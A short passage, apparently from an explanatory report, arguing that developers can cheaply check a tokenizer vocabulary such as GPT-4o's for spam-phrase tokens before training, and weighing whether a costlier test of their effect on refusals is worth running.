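But developers rarely face such a strict choice, because the early steps take so little work. The 72 hours of Chinese labelling would have covered every model that uses GPT-4o's vocabulary. An early check is also more useful than a late one, because before training a developer can remove a slogan by filtering the text and running BPE again. After training, the developer can only make a partial repair or wait for the next vocabulary. The failures of 2026 also affected people who had not typed any spam phrases.

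The refusal test is harder to justify as a routine step because it takes 77 hours of grading per language in the example, and the effect of spam tokens on refusals may be very small. Running it once in Chinese, on a model with GPT-4o's vocabulary, would show whether other developers need to run it.
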